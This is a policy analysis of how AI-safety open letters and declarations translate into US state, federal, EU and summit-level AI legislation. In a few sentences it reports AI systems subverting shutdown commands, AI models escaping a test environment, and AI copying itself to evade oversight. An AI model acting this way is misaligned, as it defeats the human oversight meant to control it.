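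A milder proposal came out on the same day as the sponsors' announcement. Common Dreams reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct a federal standards institute to publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. The same incidents prompted both proposals, so alarm about loss of control can lead to voluntary guidelines as well as to a ban.

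The superintelligence bill had no number yet when its sponsors released the text on 23 September, and Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass. It too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. A new version would face a Democratic majority but would still need the signature of President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Neither the text of S. 4214 nor the announcement and summary of the superintelligence bill mentions the Pro-Human AI Declaration. S. 4214 appeared only three weeks after the Declaration, so Sanders may have finished the bill's findings before he could have used it. That explanation does not fit the superintelligence bill, whose text he and Casar unveiled eight days after he spoke on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation in Washington.

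The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September, before the conference, with the ban, the pause and the prison terms already included, so the bill did not originate there. Attending a conference also does not count as a use of the Declaration at any of the five levels.

The Declaration and the bill overlap more in content than in wording. The Declaration calls for a working off-switch and criminal penalties for some executives, and the bill would have the new department supervise the removal of abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". This overlap alone does not show that the bill drew on the Declaration. The sponsors' papers do not quote it, although more than 300 organisations back it and a friendly senator could most easily have used it there. Those papers are a small part of what Congress has produced since March, so a hearing or floor speech could still have cited it.

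A likely reason is length. A sponsor can copy the one-sentence prohibition from the Statement on Superintelligence into a bill word for word. To quote the Declaration, a sponsor has to choose among its 33 principles, and the wording of the chosen principle will seldom be distinctive enough for a search to find the quotation.

### The Pause letter in the European Parliament

On 17 April 2023, less than four weeks after the date on the Pause letter, twelve members of the European Parliament published a reply. All twelve were working on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and two of them, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on it. They agreed with the letter's core message that the speed of progress required serious political attention, but considered some of its statements alarmist.

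The lawmakers called on von der Leyen and the US president, Joe Biden, to convene a global summit on AI, and promised to add rules for the most powerful general models to the AI Act, but they did not take up the six-month pause. A careless coder searching for the letter might record their reply as support. It is more accurate to record it as a mention, because the lawmakers partly agreed about the problem but proposed a different remedy.

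The twelve members' promise of new rules is not good evidence that the letter's other measures made it into a bill. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and in December 2022 EU governments had agreed on a position that covered general-purpose AI. The letter may have made the subject more urgent for the members, but they were already responsible for amending the proposed law.

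The reply is still a stronger reaction than most open letters get. Legislators with direct power over a bill answered within a month and made a public promise about the bill's contents. Struckman and Kupiec found that many early signatories had signed to attract regulators' attention and never expected a pause. By their standard the letter worked, even though the legislators declined its main demand.

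### The extinction statement in Brussels and London

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She said that hundreds of AI developers, academics and experts had issued a warning, then read out the whole statement.

She went on to propose a global body for AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. It would bring together scientists, companies and independent experts to assess AI's risks and benefits. The extinction statement had made no specific demands, so her proposal cannot count as adopting one. The idea was also older than the statement, since France and Canada had announced plans in 2018 for an international AI panel modelled on the climate panel.

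When a statement makes no demand, politicians who quote it can add their own. Von der Leyen called for a scientific panel, but she could as easily have called for a research budget or a ban. This may be acceptable to signatories who disagree about policy, as the Center for AI Safety expected its signatories to, but someone drafting a statement to promote a particular law has more reason to worry.

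On 24 May 2023, six days before the statement appeared, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The published account of their meeting listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. The statement therefore did not introduce the subject to Downing Street, although it probably made these threats easier to talk about in public.

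Sunak mentioned the statement when it came out, acknowledging that people would be worried by reports comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and saying the government was looking at the matter very carefully. On 26 October, a few days before Britain's AI Safety Summit, he quoted it in full in a speech about AI. He also told listeners not to lose sleep over the risk, and said some experts thought it would never materialise. Recording only the quotation would make him seem more alarmed than he was.

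### ControlAI's count of British lawmakers

The extinction statement has stayed in use longer in the British Parliament through ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence. On its website, *Superintelligent AI*, the group claimed the support of more than 125 UK lawmakers in August 2026, up from about 100 in December 2025. They come from both houses and include the former cabinet ministers Anneliese Dodds and John Whittingdale, as well as Viscount Camrose, who was minister for AI under Sunak. The group also counts more than 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters.

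The British lawmakers signed a short text that repeats the extinction statement's central claim, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The text attributes this claim to Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads. The lawmakers also call on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

This is good evidence that politicians still find the extinction statement's wording useful three years later, but weaker evidence that they support ControlAI's own goal. The text these lawmakers endorsed mentions only regulation, which the governing Labour Party had already promised in its 2024 manifesto. But the website puts the figure of 125 beneath a headline about prohibiting superintelligence, so a visitor could easily conclude that they all want a ban.

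The website's headline also changes the meaning of the warning by saying that experts consider the extinction risk from AI to be "on par with nuclear war". The extinction statement said that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside nuclear war, and someone can agree with that while thinking AI is much less dangerous than nuclear war. Bruce Schneier, who regretted signing, had read the statement in roughly this milder sense.

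The 125 names should count as one quotation with many endorsements, because ControlAI wrote the text and a member who agrees to it after a briefing has not independently decided to cite the extinction statement. The group says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries and that its British supporters signed partly because they received thousands of messages from the public. The number therefore reflects ControlAI's lobbying at least as much as the appeal of the extinction statement. Reaching the fourth level would require a supporter to put the promised regulation into a bill or ministers to propose it officially.

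### Correcting for phrases that are easy to find

Online searches find politicians' uses of the extinction statement much more reliably than their uses of the Declaration. Politicians can read out the extinction statement's 22 words in full, and most do not alter them. The Declaration has 33 principles, so anyone influenced by it will probably paraphrase. Counting quotations therefore favours short statements, most of which are narrow, even if the long ones have had just as much influence.

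A coder can estimate the size of this error by reading a random sample of speeches in full. Suppose a short statement and a long one have each influenced 20 speeches, but the statement's searchable words appear in 80 percent of the speeches influenced by the short one and only 20 percent of those influenced by the long one. The search then finds 16 speeches for the short statement and 4 for the long one, so the short statement appears four times as influential. Dividing each count by the share of speeches found gives the correct total of 20 for both (16 ÷ 0.8 and 4 ÷ 0.2).

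These figures are invented. The real shares would be hard to estimate because a reader has to decide whether a paraphrase comes from the Declaration or from the general debate, so two readers should decide separately. Even a rough correction is better than comparing the raw counts, because a drafter relying on those counts would write something short whether or not short statements lead to more laws.

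## National and state laws compared

A drafter also has to compare the measures that passed with those that failed, because quotations in speeches and bills do not show whether an appeal leads to law. Most of the best-known American AI safety measures since 2024 cover either a few extreme harms, such as biological weapons, or one familiar harm, such as sexual deepfakes. The main exception is the Great American AI Act, which its sponsors published as a discussion draft before introducing part of it as a separate bill.

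| Measure | Harms covered | Main duties or effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and similar catastrophes | Safety plans, audits, a shutdown ability, liability | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Similar catastrophes, plus loss of control | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Governor signed it, September 2025 |
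| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports | Governor signed it, December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as SB 53 | As SB 53, plus independent audits | Legislature passed it, May 2026 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes | Criminal penalties; platforms must remove images within 48 hours | President signed it, May 2025 |
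| Moratorium on state AI laws | None | Would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years | Senate removed it, July 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Catastrophes, cyberattacks, fraud, job loss | Audits, research and education programmes, a three-year block on some state laws | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophes | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports, a narrower block on state laws | Introduced July 2026; sponsor is rewriting it |

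### SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills, and Governor Gavin Newsom decided whether to sign each one. Both bills addressed catastrophes that the most powerful AI models might cause, so the number of harms they covered can't explain much of the difference in outcome.

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, reports that the bill would have put duties on developers, operators of large computing clusters and auditors. Developers would have had to report incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down completely. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that they would also have faced a form of liability for "critical harms".

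The bill had unusually varied support. Its sponsors were Encode Justice, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is concerned with human extinction, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig published a letter supporting it in August 2024. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote to Newsom in support, as did more than 120 actors, directors and musicians.

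On the other side, OpenAI wrote that the federal government should make such rules, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged a veto. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, had complained to Wiener that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and job loss. Here an influential legislator was making the distraction claim, which suggests that a narrow bill can lose support by leaving out such harms.

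In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The Los Angeles Times also quotes the message in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Yet a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same narrow focus on large models. It also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If that focus had been the decisive objection, he should have vetoed SB 53 too.

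The list of harms changed little between SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 53 added loss of control but raised the threshold for property damage from $500 million to $1 billion. The duties changed much more. Wiener dropped the shutdown requirement and the obligations on computing clusters. SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state attorney general can seek civil penalties, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains.

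Legislators added compulsory independent audits to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them from the final text, which only requires a developer to disclose whether it used outside evaluators. The harms covered by the bill stayed the same, so lawmakers and lobbyists were evidently bargaining over what companies would have to do, and much less over which catastrophes to mention.

Other things also changed after the veto. Newsom commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025 and recommended transparency and whistleblower protection, so Wiener could base his new bill on the advice of Newsom's own experts. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, although OpenAI had written to Newsom asking California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes a tumultuous year of negotiations before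 the signing.

The public case for the law had also changed. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the California Governor's Office, focuses on the industry in its headline and puts innovation next to public safety in its summary. Because so much else differed, nobody can isolate the effect of the lighter duties, but they explain the outcome better than breadth does.

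### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. In December more than 150 parents asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it without changes, although it concerns catastrophes rather than children's use of chatbots. Hochul signed it only after negotiating changes.

The original version of New York's bill required independent audits and protected whistleblowers, but CSIS notes that the signed version does neither. The final negotiations added loss of control to the risks the law covers. So in both California and New York, lawmakers added a harm to a bill while removing duties from it. Covering another catastrophe adds little work for a company that already has to write a safety framework, whereas an audit costs money and gives outsiders access to the company.

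Illinois is the main exception to the rule that lighter bills pass. In May 2026 its legislature approved SB 315, which requires audits. The month before, Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS says Mythos made even the Trump administration consider government review before release. Mythos may also have made audits easier to defend in Illinois, though the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

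The companies' position had also shifted. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress turn the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then override the states. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the plan's definition of safety leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job loss, which drive most AI regulation and impose continuing costs on companies. Khan considers the narrow definition defensible, because it covers catastrophes, but also convenient for OpenAI.

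A warning about catastrophe alone may be easier to turn into law partly because the resulting law does not affect most of a company's business. This is a serious concern for anyone who favours narrow statements.

### From A Right to Warn to SB 53

A Right to Warn, the June 2024 employees' letter, made four demands about staff who speak up, and SB 53 partly meets some of them.

| Demand in A Right to Warn | What SB 53 requires |
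|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks | No contracts or rules that stop certain staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation | An anonymous internal channel at the largest developers, with regular reports to directors |
| A culture of open criticism | Nothing |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information after other routes fail | Nothing |

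California's law protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law itself. It doesn't protect an AI company employee who warns that the company's products are entrenching inequality, although inequality was among the harms listed in the letter. California adopted part of what the signatories wanted, but only for the most extreme harms they named.

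The evidence for a direct link is weak. SB 1047, which Wiener introduced four months before the letter, also protected whistleblowers in its final form, so the idea may have reached the California Senate independently of the letter. Whistleblower protection was one of the two main parts of SB 53 when Wiener presented it in February 2025, and the transparency rules came later. CSIS connects the protection to Newsom's expert report and describes it as a widely accepted, low-cost measure.

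The federal whistleblower bill has a similar history. In August 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long record on whistleblower protection, wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI's restrictive agreements with staff, after whistleblowers complained about them to the financial regulator. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the extinction statement, introduced it in the House.

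Those agreements probably prompted both the letter and the bill. A coder should therefore record the state law as a partial match and the federal bill as a demand placed in a bill, both with no trace of the letter's influence. That would change if a document showed that Wiener or Grassley cited the letter as a reason for the provisions.

Even so, the letter's demands have done better than those of the other statements. They were cheap for companies to meet, easy to write into a contract rule, and useful to legislators who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The federal bill has not become law and will lapse in January, like the Sanders bills.

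### One harm that everyone recognises

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this rule. The Senate passed the bill without opposition, the House approved it by 409 votes to 2, and Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

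Supporters of the Take It Down Act could point to existing victims. Elliston Berry, a Texas student, was 14 when a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of her, and she campaigned for the law with Melania Trump. More than 100 organisations and several large technology companies backed it. Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that people would abuse its 48-hour removal rule to take down lawful material, but they did not dispute the harm.

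*Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, an earlier open letter on the same problem, was signed by more than 400 people, including Bengio, in February 2024. The AI researcher Andrew Critch helped to organise it. The letter called for criminal penalties for harmful deepfakes and for making AI developers responsible for preventing them. Congress adopted penalties for people who publish the images and imposed duties on platforms, but not on the companies that build image generators. Lawmakers can therefore leave out the most demanding request in a narrow statement about a present harm, as they can with a statement about catastrophe.

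The act is good evidence that one concrete harm can unite Congress, but weaker evidence that a statement about frontier AI should focus on one harm. This is because deepfakes have identifiable victims and an obvious culprit, and removing an image does not slow down a leading AI company. Agreement on deepfakes also did not extend to other AI rules. The act's Republican author, Ted Cruz, was the Senate's leading advocate of stopping states from enforcing their AI laws.

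### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill. The moratorium was an attempt at preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The House Commerce Committee approved it during a 26-hour session, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025), and the full House passed the bill by one vote on 22 May.

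State lawmakers were among the first to organise against the proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws. Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, sought Republican partners. Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) reports that Republicans from Kentucky, Alaska and Montana signed an early letter. By the end of June, 40 state attorneys general, 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress to oppose the moratorium.

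Other groups cared about different laws. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media wanted states to be free to regulate chatbots and social media, and AI safety groups wanted states to be free to pass bills like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law against AI copies of their voices.

The moratorium's supporters tried to divide the opposition with exemptions. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported that House Republicans exempted state laws with criminal penalties, and that a committee spokesperson said this would protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material. In the Senate, Cruz agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, provided those laws did not burden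 AI systems too heavily.

Blackburn withdrew from the compromise a day later, after child-safety advocates and others objected that its condition would undo the exemptions. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Even Cruz voted for removal, so senators' opposition to the idea was weaker than the margin suggests. If Blackburn had kept to the agreement, a weaker moratorium might well have become law.

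The vote against the moratorium is still the clearest success for a broad AI coalition. The moratorium had already passed the House in a bill that Republican leaders were determined to enact, so it was much more likely to become law than an ordinary bill.

### Preemption after the vote

Republican leaders tried again within five months to preempt state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that they were circulating new language and hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. They gave up in December, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

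The same article describes compromises that would have let states keep laws on children and fraud, while Trump's opposition to laws like the RAISE Act seemed unlikely to fade. Such offers are dangerous for a broad coalition because, if its most popular members get exemptions for their laws, the AI safety groups may have to defend frontier laws alone.

On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an executive order directing the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described the order as hitting California hardest.

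The White House followed in March 2026 with a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC asked for comments on a draft policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws.

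Colorado replaced its AI Act with a lighter law in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the act and before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The coalition that won in Congress had not protected any state from lawsuits, so counting only congressional votes would overstate its success.

### The Great American AI Act

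On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published their 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Besides rules for frontier AI, it covered AI literacy, the workforce, cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also lists provisions on fraud, data centre efficiency and whistleblower protection, all taken from other bipartisan bills.

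The frontier rules would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and admit independent auditors. Penalties could have reached $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Trahan's office said in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) that the blocked laws would include a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

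A bill with something for many groups might be expected to gain support from many groups, but this one drew objections from nearly every side. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) collected them:

- NetChoice, an industry group, feared that audits would expose trade secrets.
- Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.
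- The Tech Oversight Project said the draft gave up state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection.
- Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union called it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense.
- Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter".

Weingarten had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose signatories endorsed independent oversight, but the draft's audits and proposed research hub on AI and jobs were not enough to win her support. The preemption clause would have taken away states' existing power to legislate, which a union leader has good reason to value more than a promised hub that would study unemployment and make recommendations.

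The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on loss of control, praised the audits and the attention to catastrophic risk but opposed preemption. The safety group and the unions had different reasons to reject the same clause, much like the opponents of the 2025 moratorium. The White House, by contrast, was sceptical because it disliked strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

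### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. The bill is a revised version of the draft's Commerce Department provisions. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) says the bill's requirements depend on the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

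The case for the bill was almost entirely about catastrophic risk. One sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited the escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment that week. Another sponsor, Scott Peters, had joined the 2024 letter against SB 1047. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared five days after the bill, so it cannot have caused the sponsors to introduce it.

Several AI policy specialists changed their minds. The Institute for Law & AI had said that Congress should not pass the June draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption would be an excellent first step. In July Charlie Bullock, a researcher there, called the FRONTIER Act the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes Bullock and Anton Leicht, the critic of a popular AI safety movement, who thought the bill was "actually worth going for".

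Trahan's office describes these supporters as a broad coalition. They disagree about much of AI policy, but none of those quoted represents a union or a church, so the coalition was broad mainly among people who already work on AI.

The evidence suggests that preemption had been a bigger obstacle to this support than the number of subjects in the bill. The sponsors removed schools, jobs and other subjects, but they also narrowed preemption and strengthened the audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, gave those last two changes as reasons for confidence. The supporters Trahan quoted did not praise the removal of the education programmes.

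The separate bill also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protection, which AI safety groups wanted. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The sponsors may have left the protection out because employment law belongs to a different committee. On this point, the broad draft was better for the signatories of A Right to Warn than the narrow bill, even though Obernolte had sponsored the House whistleblower bill.

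Preemption became narrower but no longer had an end date. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate companies that use AI and enforce general laws. Preemption would take effect at once, but the market of independent auditors might take years to develop, so developers could escape state rules before the federal ones were working. Khan had raised the same objection to OpenAI's plan.

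### Where the two bills stand

The Great American AI Act has not advanced as a single bill since its sponsors released the draft. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September.

Smaller AI bills had moved faster. Two of them received votes of 29 to 0, according to the House Science Committee Republicans, including one directing a standards institute to write voluntary guidelines on preparing federal data for AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. But a day earlier, the House had passed a bill about data centres and energy costs, according to the Associated Press. It would place a light duty on state regulators, who would have to consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need. Rising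 electricity bills are another harm that voters can easily recognise.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, as Targeted News Service reported. The new version would set a federal minimum that overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in place. This answers the main objection from the unions and safety groups, but it removes much of what AI companies hoped to gain from a federal law, which was one set of rules for the whole country.

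The introduced bill will also lapse in January unless Congress passes it. Democrats will then control the House, so Trahan's version has better prospects in committee there. It would still have to pass the Senate and get Trump's signature.

### Are broad coalitions better at blocking?

Broad coalitions have been more successful at opposing preemption in Congress than at winning new rules. They helped to stop preemption in July 2025, it failed again that December, and in 2026 their objections led Obernolte and Trahan to narrow it. The varied supporters of SB 1047 lost, and so did the parents who wanted the RAISE Act unchanged. However, a very broad alliance helped to enact the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

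Comparing wins and losses can make a coalition look better at blocking bills than at passing them, because most bills fail regardless of who supports them. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI bill normally has a 5 percent chance of passing. A coalition that opposes such bills and cuts the chance to 2 percent will appear to win 98 times in 100, although it changed the result only three times. If the same coalition supports such bills and raises the chance to 15 percent, it will lose 85 times in 100, although it changed the result ten times.

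The July 2025 vote is more informative than most because the moratorium had a real chance of passing. It also fits the expectation that people agree more easily on what to stop than on what to enact. Musicians, parents and AI safety groups could each defend a different state law by opposing the moratorium.

The state laws suggest that a bill can pass without a broad alliance. California and New York passed frontier laws that named a few catastrophes and imposed duties the largest companies could accept. Illinois went further on audits. For a drafter who wants a law of this kind, the choice of duties probably matters more than how many harms the public statement names. A drafter who wants to protect existing state laws has more to gain from naming the different groups that would lose protections, and from getting them to agree in advance that none will accept an exemption for itself alone.

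## International declarations and the EU's list of risks

Governments have also endorsed joint statements on AI, at least one at each of four international summits held since 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. None of these texts is a treaty. The Bletchley and Paris summits seem to support the case for narrow statements, but the other two do not fit this pattern. The Bletchley Declaration gave special attention to frontier AI, and both the United States and China joined it. The Paris statement covered inclusion, sustainability and jobs, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it.

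| Text | Main subjects | Signatories | US | UK | China | Most specific undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Frontier AI risks; also bias, privacy and fairness | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Support for an international research network |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Severe risks, innovation, inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | A plan to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
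| Paris statement, February 2025 | Access, jobs, sustainability, governance | About 60 countries and blocs | No | No | Yes | A public interest AI platform and a network to study effects on jobs |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Seven themes, from skills to energy efficiency | 91 countries and organisations by March | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is broader than its reputation suggests. It lists fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content among its concerns, and describes all of them as "critically important". A long paragraph on frontier AI then covers deliberate misuse and loss of control, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Like the Red Lines call, the declaration names many harms but explains only a few.

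Joining it also required little of governments. They resolved to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which could differ "based on national circumstances". According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Britain also capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, while the Paris summit had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, which made consensus much harder.

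### Why two governments refused in Paris

In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the British minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". She added that the UK agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, which suggests that environmental language was not the obstacle to signing the statement.

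Some observers thought this explanation lacked detail. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Newsday (2025) reported that a British spokesman denied the decision was about the United States.

The American reasons for not signing are less certain because the US government published none. A White House official told NPR anonymously that it would be "inappropriate" to sign before President Trump's own AI action plan was ready (Shivaram, 2025, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*). CSIS reports a different objection, to the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. If CSIS is right, the statement's breadth did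 keep the United States from signing.

But a text about frontier risks alone would probably have done no better. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Ursula von der Leyen, who had read the extinction statement aloud in 2023, also focused on optimism and investment.

The Paris text covered many subjects but few dangers. A few days before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked* reported that a leaked draft barely mentioned AI risks. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". The people most worried about AI disliked the text for saying too little about harm, which complicates using Paris as evidence against statements that bundle many harms together.

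### Seoul's two kinds of promise

The Seoul ministers were more specific about catastrophe than the governments at Bletchley. Their statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes two severe risks: AI that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight, for example by copying itself without permission. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). A focus on severe risks was therefore not enough to keep the support of both the United States and China.

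The ministers also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and aimed to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. The Paris statement contained no thresholds. By then the United States and Britain had new governments, and France had made investment the theme of the summit.

Companies made firmer promises in Seoul than governments did. Sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* announced. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, asks each company to do the following:

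1. Publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit.
2. Set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, defined so that someone could assess whether a model has crossed them.
3. Explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds.
4. In the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot do so.

An outsider can easily check the first promise. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed four of the original sixteen companies as having published no framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. That left ten of the sixteen with a full framework ten months after the deadline. The fourth promise is much harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges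 its own safeguards.

These are the most concrete commitments from any of the four summits, and they cover only severe risks, which somewhat supports keeping a text narrow. They are also concrete because companies made them, and a company can promise to publish a document without persuading a parliament or a rival state.

### The same government signs in New Delhi

The New Delhi declaration is the best test of the Paris result, because the Trump administration signed it a year after refusing the Paris text. Its subjects were hardly narrower. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft from nine days before the declaration's date, which covers skills, social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources and economic growth. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists the US, China, the EU and the UK among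 the first 88 to adopt the declaration, and New India Samachar's *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) later put the total at 91 countries and organisations.

The draft requires almost nothing of signatories. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and most of its verbs are like "take note of" and "recognize". It does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "climate" or "diversity". The adopted version seems to require little more, since TRT World found no concrete commitments in it. China signed it, although TIME reported that China was "all but absent" from the summit.

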